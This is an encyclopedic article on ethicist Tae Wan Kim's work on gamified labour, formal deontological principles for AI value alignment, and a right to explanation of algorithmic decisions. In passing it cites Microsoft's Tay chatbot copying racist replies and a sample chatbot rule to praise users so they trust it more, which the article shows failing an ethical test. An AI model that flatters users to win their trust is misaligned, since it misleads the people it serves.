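# Tae Wan Kim: career and work on business ethics and AI ethics

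## Training, posts and the move from business ethics to AI

Tae Wan Kim is a business ethicist and an associate professor at the Tepper School of Business, part of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He trained in philosophy and then in business ethics. Since the late 2010s, much of his writing has been about artificial intelligence: how a machine's decisions could be morally right, what companies owe to people evaluated by algorithms, and how Confucian thought applies to robots.

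Business ethics is the study of what companies and the people in them owe to others. Wharton Magazine's *Bright Ideas Big Impact*, a 2018 survey of research by Wharton School graduates, gave two examples of such questions from Kim's work: how a company can lay off workers respectfully, and whether Facebook should explain its algorithms to its users. Machine ethics is the study of how a machine could make morally right decisions. Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values or sound ethical principles. The distinction between those two aims matters a good deal for Kim, because what people value can differ from what is right.

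Business ethics and AI ethics overlap wherever a company lets software make a decision. A bank that uses a program to reject loan applicants still has an obligation to them, and how the program works partly determines whether the bank can meet it.

### Education and posts

Kim's first degree was in philosophy, at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, according to ExpertFile's *Tae Wan Kim*, an entry in a commercial directory of experts. Coursalytics' *Tae Wan Kim*, an old profile on a site that lists executive courses, dates the degree to 2007. He completed a doctorate in ethics and legal studies at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, Wharton, in 2012. He had started it by 2007, when he joined the Society for Business Ethics, the field's scholarly association, as a Wharton doctoral student, according to the Society's *Introducing Tae Wan Kim, New Member of the Board of Directors*.

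The profiles of Kim published by the Society, Wharton and MIT don't give his dissertation title, committee or adviser. Two Wharton professors, Thomas Donaldson and Alan Strudler, are about equally plausible as his adviser, though the evidence for each is circumstantial. Donaldson, a leading business ethicist, directed Wharton's doctoral program in ethics and legal studies from 2002 to 2008, including when Kim entered it. Kim's earliest listed article, written with Katherina Glac in 2009, concerns integrative social contracts theory, an account of business obligations that Donaldson developed with Thomas Dunfee. Wharton School's *Thomas Donaldson* lists papers he wrote with Kim but does not mention supervising him. Strudler and Kim published an article together in the year Kim graduated.

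The Org's *Tae Wan Kim*, another commercial directory entry, dates his start at Carnegie Mellon to September 2012, and the Coursalytics profile lists him as teaching there in 2013. That profile still calls him an assistant professor, but Wharton Magazine listed him as an associate professor by mid-2018. As of December 2026, the Tepper School of Business still lists him among its ethics faculty as Associate Professor of Business Ethics.

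For some years he also held the Xerox Junior Faculty Chair, an endowed position for younger professors. ExpertFile lists him in the chair in 2020, and the Society's announcement and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Tae Wan Kim* also describe him as holding it. His term has probably ended, because Tepper's current listing includes John Hooker's endowed chair but shows none for Kim.

MIT Sloan Management Review also lists Kim as affiliated with two Carnegie Mellon centers outside the business school: the Block Center for Technology and Society, part of Heinz College, and CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. He has also served on committees for an ethics initiative of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and for the main academic conference on AI, ethics and society. These posts put him in regular contact with engineers and computer scientists, which is less common for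 a business ethicist than readers might expect.

### Awards and offices

Kim has twice won the prize for the best article of the previous year in Business Ethics Quarterly, the journal of the Society for Business Ethics. He won in 2015 for "Decent Termination: A Moral Case for Severance Pay", which he wrote alone. The 2017 prize went to "Hierarchies and Dignity: A Confucian Communitarian Approach", by Jessica Kennedy, Kim and Strudler. When Kim joined the Society's board, he was the only person who had won the prize twice.

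The prize carries some weight in the field because the journal accepts few papers. Arnold (2015), in *From the Editor*, put its acceptance rate at 5 percent over three years. In 2017 the editor of Business Ethics Quarterly explained that the committee had admired "Hierarchies and Dignity" for asking how a company's chain of command can be reconciled with the dignity of the people at the bottom of it, and for drawing practical advice from the answer. Donaldson, who published a paper with Kim the following year, was one of the committee's three members. Neither winning article is about AI. Kim's AI work has come closest with an article on the right to an explanation, written with Bryan Routledge, which was among the 2023 finalists.

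Kim joined the board of the Society for Business Ethics in 2021. ExpertFile, a commercial profile site, says he became "President-elect" that year, which overstates his position or is at least premature. According to Society for Business Ethics' *Board of Directors*, a member normally serves five years, acting as secretary in the second, program chair in the third and president in the fourth. Kim did become program chair. Society for Business Ethics' *Call for Submissions and Reviewers* (2023) names him in that role for the August 2024 conference in Chicago, and Society for Business Ethics' *January 2024* (2024), a newsletter to its then nearly 400 members, credits him with assembling the program.

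Kim appears to have chaired the conference but not served as president of the Society for Business Ethics. The presidency would normally have followed in 2024–25, but the society's *Former Officers* lists Christopher Wong Michaelson as president for that year and has no entry for Kim. The only year missing from the list is 2022–23, when Kim would have been secretary under the usual rotation.

### Collaborators

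Kim writes with other people more often than most philosophers do, and four co-authors matter most for what follows.

Donaldson is now an emeritus professor of legal studies and business ethics at Wharton, and a co-founder and past president of the Society. He and Kim wrote "Rethinking Right" (2018), on how management researchers can know what is right, and then wrote a 2021 paper on value alignment with Hooker. In a 2019 chapter of his own, Donaldson objected that business researchers use descriptive evidence to reach conclusions about what ought to be done. His objection rests on what philosophers call the is-ought gap, the thesis that facts alone never entail what ought to be done. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker made the same objection to the designers of AI systems in their 2021 paper.

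Strudler holds doctorates in law and philosophy-related study from the University of Arizona, and Coursalytics' *Alan Strudler* lists him as a Wharton professor of legal studies and business ethics. He is Kim's main collaborator on Confucian ethics in the workplace. Kim, Strudler and Rosemarie Monge also wrote a 2015 article on a problem that psychology seems to pose for ethics. Psychologists have found that well-meaning people often act against their own moral beliefs because of ordinary mental limitations. If people ought to do only what they can do, and generally cannot live up to the principles ethicists prescribe, then those principles look practically irrelevant. The three authors call this the Radical Behavioral Challenge and argue that business ethics can answer it.

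Hooker, Kim's senior colleague at Tepper, has held professorships there in both business ethics and operations research (the mathematics of planning and decision-making), a rare combination. The papers he and Kim have written since 2018 draw on both fields, stating ethical principles in formal logic. Routledge's collaboration with Kim began with a working paper on algorithmic transparency and trust and led to the article that reached the 2023 shortlist.

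### From gamified work to machine ethics

Kim's first papers on technology were about workers and gamification, the use of game elements such as points, badges and leaderboards in activities that are not games. He presented a workshop paper on the ethics of gamification in 2015, with both exploitation and manipulation in its title, and published "More than Just a Game" with Kevin Werbach in 2016. Another article from the same period, "Gamification of Labor and the Charge of Exploitation", focuses on exploitation. Exploiting workers means taking unfair advantage of them, for instance by rewarding extra effort with a badge that costs nothing, while manipulating them means getting the effort by working around their judgment.

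He returned to the subject in 2026 with "When Work Becomes a Game", which adds a further criticism. Miller summarized the argument for the university in *Study Finds That Workplace Gamification Erodes Employee Moral Agency*. Employers adopt points and rankings because these channel workers' enthusiasm without open compulsion. The rewards then draw attention away from the purpose of the task. A nurse or a help-desk worker who once acted to help someone begins to act for the badge. If the change lasts, Kim argues, "actions remain right in outcome but become defective in moral quality". The patient gets the same help, but the employee's conduct loses some of its moral worth, which can happen even while performance improves. Kim argues that this also harms the organization as a whole, because members of a profession gradually lose their shared language for justifying what they do when metrics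 replace reasons.

The argument rests on an old distinction between doing the right thing and deserving moral credit for it. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives correct change only because honesty is good for trade, acts rightly but earns no moral credit. The argument has little to offer readers who judge conduct purely by results, since they will see no loss here. Even those who accept the distinction may ask why points are worse than wages, since nearly everyone works partly for a reward. Kim's best reply is probably that the harm arises when a design durably redirects people from their own values to the incentive, which a leaderboard that refreshes all day might do and pay need not.

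The paper's cases do not settle whether leaderboards in fact do so, which is a question for psychologists. One case concerns Omnicare, a pharmaceutical services company that gamified its help desk. An employee there described looking forward each night to seeing which badges had come in. The remark shows excitement about badges, but not that the employee cared less about the callers. The other case concerns former US Air Force drone operators, who spoke of a "PlayStation mentality" and compared their missions to a video game. Screens and remote controls could produce that attitude without a points system. The cases make the worry vivid and plausible, but measuring how common the loss is would require comparing workers' motives before and after a company introduces such a system.

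After studying gamification, in which software influences people's decisions, Kim turned to software that makes decisions itself. "Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty", a chapter he wrote with Vikram Bhargava, appeared in the 2017 collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*. Moral uncertainty means having to act without knowing which moral view is correct. Suppose a self-driving car cannot stop in time and will kill several people unless it swerves and kills one. A view that counts only results favors swerving, but a view on which it is wrong to turn a danger onto a bystander may forbid it. A human driver would react in a fraction of a second, and few would blame the driver either way, but a manufacturer has to choose a rule months ahead and install it in every car.

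Philosophers have proposed treating such choices somewhat like bets. The decision-maker estimates how likely each moral view is to be true and how good or bad each option would be under each view, then picks the option with the best weighted total. The main objection is that rival views have no common scale, so there is no agreed way to compare four additional deaths under one theory with a violated right under another.

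Around the same time, Kim was working with Alan Scheller-Wolf on a paper about technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to machines. Its title extends the topic beyond lost income to meaning in life and "the purpose of future business". If companies come to need few workers, providing work can no longer do much to justify them, and people who found purpose in their jobs will have to find it elsewhere. This is still traditional business ethics, prompted by automation.

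Kim's work on machine ethics proper began in 2018, when he and Hooker presented "Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics" at the AI, ethics and society conference. According to the Coursalytics profile, he had joined the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, in 2017.

Judging by the dates, Kim's interest seems to have moved from managing workers by software, to cars and automation, and then to the ethics of the machine itself, with Hooker's influence growing toward the end. His public statements give reasons for the interest but do not describe this progression. In 2018 he told Wharton Magazine that new technologies had made it harder than ever to hold businesses accountable, and he listed "machine business ethics", meaning teaching ethics to AI, among his next projects. The Society's 2021 announcement says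 one of his goals is to develop the common ground between business ethics and technology ethics. He made his strongest claim in an undated Carnegie Mellon University video, *AI Should Not Simply Mimic Human Behavior*, where he said that business ethics now means AI ethics because AI powers most business and companies would not make profits without it.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Many firms would survive without machine learning, and severance pay raises the same moral questions whether or not an algorithm chose whom to dismiss. Kim's own publications don't support it either, since in 2021 he published an article on when surgeons should divide a donated liver between two patients. The claim is easier to defend if it is about where companies now make many of their morally important decisions.

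Kim's recent work on AI returns to the subject of labor. In "Are We Horses? Rethinking Data as Labor" (2026), he and Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University start from a comparison economists have used, that AI will replace human workers as the car replaced the horse. They ask what people are contributing in the meantime. As Miller reports in *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, they answer that technology companies treat users' data like horse manure, a byproduct to collect for free, although AI systems depend on it. Kim and Vincent call clicking, scrolling and solving online puzzles a "thin form of labor", and they favor data unions and data strikes through which users could bargain over terms.

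The label fits some of these activities better than others. Someone who identifies traffic lights in photographs to get past a reCAPTCHA, a test that screens out bots, is doing a small task that a company would otherwise have to pay for. Someone reading a friend's posts is not obviously working, and gets a free service in return. But the case for bargaining may not need the label, because users who can withhold something valuable by acting together have leverage over a platform whether or not what they do counts as work.

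## Ethical principles for AI, written in formal logic

Between 2018 and 2021 Kim wrote five papers with Hooker, three of them also with Donaldson, on how to build ethical principles into AI systems. Kim and his co-authors propose taking the principles from moral philosophy and the facts needed to apply them from observation. The principles come from deontology, the tradition associated with Kant that judges acts by principles and duties, not by results alone. They state the principles in formal logic so that a designer can check a machine's rules against them one at a time.

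### Norms and facts in business ethics

The idea grew out of an older problem in business ethics, which is how to combine facts about what businesspeople do with claims about what they should do. Kim's 2009 article with Glac discussed one answer, integrative social contracts theory. In that theory, communities may set many of their own business norms, which researchers can discover by observation, but a local norm binds people only if it is compatible with more basic principles that hold everywhere. Kim and Donaldson's "Rethinking Right" took up the same problem in management research.

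The AI papers keep the same structure. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), the fullest statement of the proposal, cites Donaldson's 1994 and 2012 articles on facts and norms in business. In its method, people's observed values matter as facts but cannot be the final standard.

### Why imitation is not enough

A common approach to value alignment is to have a machine infer people's values from their behavior. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker call this "mimetic" alignment and contrast it with "anchored" alignment, which ties the machine's behavior to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty or health. A mimetic machine would be about as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored machine would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman about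 where his victim is.

Their main objection to pure imitation is the is-ought gap. Even if few people tell the truth, it does not follow that lying is ethical, because the premise contains nothing about right and wrong. A designer can make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, but that premise is hard to accept, since most people cheat a little and nobody wants to adopt every value they see in others.

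The papers' standard example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Microsoft shut it down after some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages and it began to reply in kind. The case mainly shows that bad data produce bad behavior, which better data might have prevented. The philosophical point, that choosing good training examples already takes an ethical judgment, is clearer in the case of a robotic wheelchair. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) explains that the wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street. It behaved well because its training examples were good.

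The same problem affects the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Its scenarios leave out race and ethnicity, which keeps one kind of prejudice out of the data. Kim and colleagues point out that this omission is itself an ethical choice and leaves the public's other preferences unexamined. In 2018 they classed one method of pooling these answers as partly anchored because it aimed to maximize utility, but by 2019 they doubted that any method of adding up preferences could bridge the is-ought gap.

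Designers might rely on experts instead. Susan and Michael Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics, trained a system on professional ethicists' intuitions about medical cases. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim replied that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence was indirect. They admitted in a footnote that the review they cited covered whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, not the quality of their intuitions. The 2021 paper cites better evidence, including two studies by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman. These found that the order in which philosophers read moral cases affects their judgments, and that training and reflection do not remove such biases.

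The is-ought gap means that anyone who trains a machine on human behavior also needs a moral premise, but it doesn't determine which one. And if philosophers' judgments are biased, their choice of principles could be biased too. Hooker and Kim respond by deriving the principles from what it means to act for a reason, without relying on reactions to particular cases.

### The generalization principle

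The derivation starts from the action plan, a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". To be consistent, anyone who takes a set of reasons to justify an action must accept that the same reasons justify it for everyone else. This leads to the generalization principle, which says that agents must be able to rationally believe that their reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. A shoplifter who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it violates this principle. If everyone in his position stole, shops would lock up their watches, and he could no longer get away with it.

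Kim and colleagues write the condition as follows:

◇_a P(∀x(C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

- **a** is the agent whose plan is under test. For a machine, this is the person who designs the software.
- **C(a)** means that the reasons apply to a, and **A(a)** that a takes the action.
- **C(x) ⇒_x A(x)** means that agent x regards the reasons as justifying the action. The arrow does not stand for logical implication.
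- **∀x** means "for every agent x", and **∧** means "and".
- **P(...)** means that what is in the brackets is physically possible.
- **◇_a** means that a can rationally believe what follows; in other words, rationality does not require a to deny it.

Agent a must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while a's reasons still apply and a still acts on them.

Suppose the designer of a self-driving ambulance writes the rule "if siren and lights would get the ambulance there sooner, use them". C(a) is "siren and lights would get the ambulance there sooner", and A(a) is "use siren and lights". Putting these into the formula gives a test proposition, a statement that must be true for the rule to be ethical. In this case, the test proposition is that the designer can rationally believe siren and lights would still save time if all ambulances used them on all trips, emergency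 or not.

Whether that is true depends on other drivers. If most of them would start to ignore sirens, the siren would no longer save time, so the proposition would be false and the rule unethical. The proposition comes from ethics, and surveys or machine learning can provide evidence about the drivers. Popular opinion about whether the rule is ethical does not directly affect whether it is.

The result depends heavily on how the designer describes the reasons. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) imagine splitting the rule into many narrow ones, each covering one pair of locations at one time of day. Each would pass, because it would apply too rarely to change how drivers behave. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that captures the real reason, which here is to transport patients faster.

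This is a sensible fix, but it depends heavily on identifying the real reason. Hooker and Kim leave this to people, and say their method needs human judgment "only in matters of fact". A person's reason for acting may be a fact about that person, but a rule that a team of engineers wrote and revised over several years may have no single reason behind it.

### Utility and autonomy

The utility principle requires that an agent can rationally believe an action will produce at least as much total expected benefit, across everyone affected, as any available alternative. Unlike ordinary utilitarianism, it compares only actions that have passed the other two tests, so no gain in welfare can justify an action that fails either one.

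In some countries, drivers pull into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. Elsewhere the same move could cause a crash. A designer should find out which custom prevails locally, because it affects how much harm the maneuver would do.

The autonomy principle forbids an action plan that the agent is rationally bound to believe will interfere with someone else's ethical action plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans are compatible if the agent can rationally believe either that both actions could take place or that the reasons for them could never apply together. Suppose a woman plans to cross the street if no cars are coming, and a bystander pulls her out of the path of a car she has not seen. The bystander uses force but does not violate her autonomy, because her plan did not include crossing in front of a car.

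The argument for this principle is that someone who overrides another person's plans must accept that others could have the same reasons to override theirs, and would then be "deciding not to do what I decide to do", which is a contradiction. This inference is open to question, because people can accept that others would be justified in stopping them in some situation without having decided to be stopped.

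The definition is also narrow, because it protects plans but not wishes. Hooker and Kim discuss a nursing-home patient who refuses her medication and does not want a robotic assistant to tell the staff. In their view, telling the staff does not violate her autonomy, because her wish to keep the refusal secret is not a plan. Telling them would violate it if they then stopped her from going out as she had planned, unless she had agreed to such reports when she moved in. Many readers will think the robot wrongs her in both cases.

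In the braking example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues argue that braking satisfies the autonomy principle because the driver can rationally believe that a rear-end crash might not happen, "even if this is improbable". Not braking violates the principle, since the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian would still be able to carry out their plans. The driver should therefore brake, and Kim and colleagues see no need to apply the utility principle because only one option is left.

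They do not discuss what this implies about risk. The verdict is the same whether the chance of a crash with the car behind is 1 percent or 90 percent, because a safe stop is possible in both cases. Probabilities would matter under the utility principle, but they end the analysis before applying it. The verdict also depends on treating serious harm to the pedestrian as certain. If the pedestrian had even a small chance of jumping clear, not braking would pass by the same standard, and the choice would depend on the utility principle.

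Because very little in traffic is certain, the autonomy test as written would rarely rule out anything on the road. A probability threshold might solve this, but the choice of threshold would need a justification.

### What the authors concede

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not defend their three principles in any detail, try to show that deontology is better than its rivals, or claim that the list is complete. In other work, Kim starts from Confucian ethics instead. They borrow the notation of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, without adding a formal semantics or a system of proof. The formulas make the principles more exact, but a computer could not derive verdicts from them as they stand.

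The most important concession engineers must make is that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions has to consist of rules. Kim and his coauthors note that programmers have long experience with very large rule-based systems, and that an ordinary car already runs on more than 100,000 lines of code. But they do not assess whether rules can handle the complexity of real decisions.

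Hooker restated the proposal, without Kim as a co-author, in "Declarative Ethics for AI Systems", a short position paper in Nerode and Liu's workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024). In this version, the AI system contains only if-then rules. A separate system generates the test propositions and uses machine learning to evaluate them offline.

Hooker also answers a common question about how strict logical rules can allow for exceptions. He says the reasons in each rule describe the circumstances in which it applies, so a rule can be as specific to its context as necessary. This works for exceptions that designers foresee but does not help much in situations nobody thought of, which is a large part of why engineers turned from written rules to machine learning.

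### Machines that act for reasons

"Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical" applies the same theory to the fear that independent machines will turn against people. Hooker and Kim argue that an action is autonomous if the agent's reasons can explain it, and that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent. Ethical principles, in their view, are conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent, so an autonomous action cannot be unethical. A robot that cooks its owner's cat for dinner may be independent of human control, but it is not autonomous in this sense.

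The argument is valid but less reassuring than the title suggests, because refusing to call a dangerous machine autonomous doesn't make it less dangerous. The theory also implies, awkwardly, that a careful thief with a clear plan is not, strictly speaking, acting at all. Hooker and Kim accept that they offer no engineering solution and say that a better concept of autonomy has to come first. The article is most useful as a description of what a machine would need to apply ethical principles itself: reasons for what it does, and the ability to work out what would happen if everyone acted on those reasons.

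Language models are hard to fit into this approach because developers train them instead of writing them as rules. In 2018 Kim and colleagues offered a partial answer, suggesting that a neural network's output could serve as the "if" part of an action plan, as in "if the network recommends the siren, use the siren". Hooker and Kim acknowledge that testing such a rule requires knowing what would happen if every ambulance followed the network, which is difficult when nobody can see how the network produces its output. They add in a note that this output is a cause of a robot's behavior, not a reason for it.

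A person could apply the generalization test to the reasons a language model gives for its answer, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer, in which case the test would show little. The method is more promising for the written instructions that companies give their models. One such instruction might be "if praising users' work will make them trust the chatbot more, praise it". If every chatbot did this, users would learn to discount the praise, and it would no longer win their trust. The instruction therefore fails the test, and a company could discover this without looking inside the model. The papers do not address whether the model would then follow a better instruction.

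In their 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues compared machine learning to fast, intuitive thinking and questioned whether purely associative neural networks could reason systematically with rules. That doubt is less convincing now that language models work through problems in long written steps. The paper's is-ought argument is unaffected, because even a model that reasons well needs a moral premise to reason from.

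There is little evidence that other researchers have taken up the proposal. The 2024 restatement came from one of its original authors. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023. Their reference list includes nothing by Kim or Hooker, although it does not name every paper they reviewed. They found that work on deontology was mostly theoretical analysis, with few working systems. Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, took a different approach, better suited to trained systems. They used Kant's ethics to assess fairness metrics, which are statistics used to check whether a model treats social groups equally.

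### A larger role for moral judgments

Kim also co-wrote "Computational ethics" (2022) with Edmond Awad and a large group of philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists. They propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls in which people adjust general principles and considered judgments about cases until the two fit together. Studies of how people make moral decisions would then help engineers design ethical AI. The group included Susan and Michael Anderson, whose reliance on ethicists' intuitions Kim had criticized four years earlier.

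The article is consistent with the 2021 paper on the is-ought gap, because in reflective equilibrium one weighs "this would be wrong" as a moral claim against others and does not infer that something is wrong from the fact that people think so. The two are much harder to reconcile on the role of moral judgments. In 2021 Kim and colleagues insisted that learning from observation "does none of the normative work", whereas in reflective equilibrium a firm judgment about a case can count against a principle.

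If most thoughtful people believe that the robot wrongs the nursing-home patient by reporting her refusal, reflective equilibrium gives some reason to revise the definition of autonomy. Under Hooker and Kim's method, the definition stands and those people are mistaken. Kim could hold a middle position, since he and Hooker allowed in 2018 that intuition may be an important part of ethical reasoning, though not an argument in itself. But the 2021 paper's method requires the principles to rest on the logic of action alone, and they would not if judgments about cases could correct them.

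## The right to an explanation and companies' responsibility for AI

When a company uses software to decide who gets a loan or a job interview, the people affected often can't find out why. A right to an explanation would let them demand to know how and why an algorithm reached a decision about them. Kim and Routledge, a finance professor, defend such a right on moral grounds in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2021). The article is about what a company owes people after its machine has made a decision about them, while Kim's papers on value alignment are about which rules a machine should follow.

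Their main example is the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple developed with Goldman Sachs and launched in August 2019. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times that of his wife, Jamie, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said it did not base decisions on gender. The bank's statement explained little to her, because a model can disadvantage women without using gender as an input if it relies on information that correlates with gender.

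Kim and Routledge take the story from Jamie Hansson's magazine article and describe her as a victim of discrimination. New York's financial regulator investigated the card and reported in March 2021 that it found no violation of fair lending law, though it criticized the card's customer service and transparency. The example is still useful because she had no way to tell whether the company had wronged her.

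### Consent and trust

Companies usually justify their use of personal data on the grounds that users accepted the terms of service. Kim and Routledge analyze such consent as a relation with four parts, in which person A consents to company B doing φ under explanation ψ. For a credit card, φ is the processing of the applicant's data and ψ is the description the company gives beforehand. The consent is meaningful only if A is competent, chooses freely and is reasonably well informed by ψ. Ordinary informed consent therefore already includes a right to an explanation in advance.

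With machine learning, that advance explanation can't be complete. Companies use these systems to find patterns that nobody specified, the systems change as new data arrive, and the data may later be used for purposes that nobody foresaw. The philosopher Onora O'Neill similarly argued that a doctor can't describe every risk before treatment. Kim and Routledge argue that if users agree in advance to whatever happens, their consent is so uninformed that it is of poor quality and does little to justify what the company does next.

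Their first premise is that consent to unpredictable uses of data is incomplete without an assurance of trust. Like someone making a promise, a company that asks for consent invites people to rely on it in matters it cannot yet describe. Users need reason to think the company will answer for its conduct if it breaks the rules that the relationship creates, but they need not believe that it cares about them, which would be naive.

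The second premise is that a company's readiness to explain its decisions afterwards gives users that reason. Kim and Routledge describe this readiness inconsistently, in their outline as "unique" in helping to provide assurance and later as a fitting sign that is "perhaps not exhaustive". Independent audits or guaranteed compensation might also show that a company is accountable. If they can do so equally well, consent could be complete without a right to an explanation, and the argument would show only that explanations are one good way to earn trust.

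The argument also applies only where consent matters. Kim and Routledge accept that where a company can justifiably act without consent, the right "loses much of its normative ground". This probably excludes many decisions by police and courts, which assess people without asking their permission. A rival defense, Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021), avoids the problem by starting from people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to understand a decision well enough to stand up for themselves.

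### Two rights after the decision

Kim and Routledge take their classification of explanations from the legal scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. An ex ante explanation comes before an automated decision and an ex post explanation comes after it. A generic explanation describes how the system works in general, while a specific one gives the reasons for a particular decision. An ex ante explanation can only be generic, because no decision has been made yet. An ex post explanation can be either, and people may learn something new from a generic one if the system has changed since they signed up.

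Kim and Routledge argue that people whom a company has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial explanation*. Compensation is not enough, they say, because victims need to know what happened in order to identify who is responsible and what needs correcting, and because a genuine apology includes an account of the wrong. The explanation is "the kind that a wrongdoer is supposed to offer to a victim", and it need not be technical.

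People who have suffered no harm have a right to an *updating explanation*, which tells them on request how the company has used their data since they agreed. Kim and Routledge compare them to a patient who lets a surgeon remove tissue. If researchers later want to study the tissue, the patient should have a chance to refuse, because nobody could have described the study at the time of the operation. Trust should also change with the evidence, and users who never receive evidence can't sensibly decide whether to stay or leave. For example, a job seeker might ask a search engine whether her activity on other websites has affected which vacancies she sees.

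The remedial right depends on the updating right. A remedial explanation is only for people who have been harmed, but Jamie Hansson could not have proved harm without first getting an explanation. Kim and Routledge recognize this and call a remedial right without an updating right merely nominal.

Kim and Routledge extend the updating right to people who never receive a decision, such as someone whose answers to an online puzzle help train an image recognition system. That person may object to military uses of the system and want to know about them. They concede that one record among a billion has a negligible effect on a model, so there may be nothing to explain about that person's data. A company could still tell all contributors where the data went.

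### What an explanation could contain

To show what they have in mind, Kim and Routledge use a simple scoring rule, a weighted sum of an applicant's characteristics. With three characteristics it is:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

Here y is the decision (such as a credit limit), each x is one of the applicant's characteristics, and each β is the weight the system has learned to give that characteristic. The following numbers are invented.

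| Characteristic | Weight | Applicant | Adds to her limit | Average applicant | Adds to average limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $0.10 per dollar | $60,000 | $6,000 | $70,000 | $7,000 | −$1,000 |
| Credit history | $500 per year | 1 year | $500 | 15 years | $7,500 | −$7,000 |
| Late payments | −$2,000 each | 1 | −$2,000 | 1 | −$2,000 | $0 |
| **Credit limit** | | | **$4,500** | | **$12,500** | **−$8,000** |

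A generic explanation describes the weights the system gives to different factors. Every applicant would learn that income and a long credit history raise the credit limit and that late payments lower it. Real systems may have thousands of weights, and a full list would be unreadable and would reveal the company's model. Kim and Routledge suggest reporting the five or ten most important weights, or grouping related ones, so that salary and bonuses both come under "income".

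A specific explanation concerns what Kim and Routledge call impact, the weight multiplied by the applicant's own value. This is informative only if the company compares the applicant with some benchmark. Her credit history has the smallest impact of the three factors, at $500, but it accounts for $7,000 of her $8,000 shortfall relative to the average applicant. From this comparison, she learns that her short history is the main problem and that a $10,000 raise would add only $1,000 to her limit.

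She does not know why credit history counts for so much. If wives more often use cards held in their husbands' names, a rule that rewards long credit histories will disadvantage women even though it does not use gender. Kim and Routledge say a short list of factors is inadequate when it hides such a correlation. The company would then have to look at how the rule affects men and women as groups, which goes beyond explaining one decision.

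### Objections the article considers

Many machine learning systems are more complex than a weighted sum. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so there may be no single figure for how much a short credit history counted against an applicant. Kim and Routledge point to research on explainable AI, but admit that the field has no agreed standard for a good explanation and that they can't supply one. They add that developers benefit from understanding their models, and that a company may reasonably choose a less accurate model that it can explain.

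Another objection is that doctors have professional duties to patients that technology companies don't have to users. Kim and Routledge reply that companies become trustees when people entrust their data to them. They compare users to shareholders, who can't supervise a firm's managers directly and so have a right to regular information. The comparison gives a good idea of how updating explanations might work. But directors already have duties of loyalty to shareholders, and whether companies have similar duties to users is the point in dispute. Kim and Routledge grant that the idea needs much more support.

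They also acknowledge that a right to an explanation would not fix the problem of companies whose business depends on surveillance and manipulation. They say it would still be a useful starting point, because users who learn that a company has misused their data can adjust how much they trust it. This is less helpful to users who depend on a service and have no alternative.

### The case against a right

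Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations can help people check a decision for fairness, pursue their own goals and spot wider harm to society. But for there to be a right to explanation, these benefits must be great enough to justify the burden on whoever has to provide the explanations. Taylor doubts that they are, for three reasons.

- To explain a decision is, at least in part, to identify what made a difference to it, and with complex systems this may be impossible.
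- People often want to know the reason a factor counted, and an automated system may have no reasons to give. Taylor compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained.
- The right would subject banks, schools and hospitals to far more scrutiny than anyone applied to human actuaries or bank managers.

Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. On this view, a system that consistently favors the rich is objectionable regardless of how it works internally.

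Taylor does not cite Kim and Routledge, but their approach answers the second point fairly well. They want the explanation to come from the company, which does have reasons, since it chose the data and the goal and decided to use the system. Taylor allows that a system might have reasons by proxy in this way, but notes that companies usually keep them secret. A right to an explanation is meant to change that. Evaluating outcomes also can't replace the explanation Kim and Routledge want, because an audit might show that a lender treats women fairly overall without giving one woman the reason for her low credit limit.

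Taylor's first point is harder to answer. A company that can't trace its system's decisions can't honestly promise to explain them, so the promise gives users no good reason for trust. Kim and Routledge would have to say that the company should use a simpler system for important decisions, or tell users beforehand how little it can explain. Using a simpler system could do harm where the opaque one is much more accurate, as in some medical diagnosis.

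In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases no such right exists. In their view, the most plausible versions of it are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from such a right. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of similar areas of science policy. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

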